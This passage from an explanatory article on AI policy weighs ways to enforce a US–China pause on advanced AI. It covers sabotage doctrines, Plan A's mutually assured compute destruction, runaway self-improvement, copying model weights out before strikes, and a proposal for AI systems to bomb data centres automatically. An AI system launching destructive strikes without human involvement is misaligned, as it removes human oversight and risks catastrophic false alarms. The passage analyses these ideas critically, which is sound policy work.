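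The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development at 75 per cent. Using that figure, Gan calculates that the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from breaking the pause. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from a race has fallen enough to make the leader's threat to join one credible, and the pause then holds until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is only 25 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that it holds for just 0.1 months.

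The governments most eager for a pause may therefore be the least able to enforce it by threatening to race, so they would need another way to respond to violations.

Sanctions are the usual response to cheating, though neither model includes them. The nuclear cases suggest that they would work less well against China than against a country that depended on the United States. A response window of a few months also leaves little time for economic pressure to work. The United States could stop chip deliveries within days, but that would not affect chips already installed. Sanctions would probably be more effective as a penalty agreed in advance, which a government would have to weigh before it cheated.

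A government could also threaten to wreck the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect rivals to sabotage its projects, perhaps by secretly spoiling training runs and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position.

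A government that fears very powerful AI could sabotage a rival's project without building such AI itself, which a threat to race would require, but sabotage could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* criticises the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war by China. A state that bombed data centres on its rival's soil would also risk war, but as the attacker rather than the developer.

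Plan A aims to make sabotage less likely to escalate. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them an encrypted signal to continue. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* treats it as a version of the Hendrycks proposal.

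### Days instead of months

Forethought, a research group sympathetic to Plan A, doubts that this would work, mainly because so much compute would have accumulated. The plan restricts software but lets total compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that every tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

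Gan's response windows are much longer because they measure how long a follower, starting from a lower level, needs to catch up with a leader that has paused. Under Plan A, a cheater would start from expert-level AI and aim for superintelligence, and inspectors who needed several days to confirm a breach might be too late. The cheater could also copy its models out of the data centres before the missiles arrived.

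Forethought worries most about whether the victim of a breach would go through with destroying the cheat's data centres. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from firing first under nuclear deterrence would here stop it from punishing a breach, because if China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. Forethought also thinks the two countries would have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, or the cheat would quickly rebuild.

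Punishing an American breach would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the plan's 2040 figures, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Each would keep some older chips in storage that the other could not destroy. The United States has 80 per cent of those stored chips and China has 8 per cent. With only those chips left, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

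Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a breach. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies before anyone checked it. The proposal also conflicts with the understanding on military AI that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, under which humans are always involved.

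A less drastic idea is to make fewer chips. Forethought leans towards limiting compute first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but destroying trillions of dollars' worth of data centres would be very hard. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so freezing compute would stop the pause from getting harder to keep. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks heavy limits on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

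The drawback is that software spreads more easily than hardware. A hidden project could copy each improvement and do more with the chips it had. Limits on compute might push companies towards smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read, which Forethought considers probably less safe than larger models that reason in plain text. A freeze would also be politically difficult, because it would end the data-centre boom that Trump is relying on for economic growth and require China to stop building while it was still behind.
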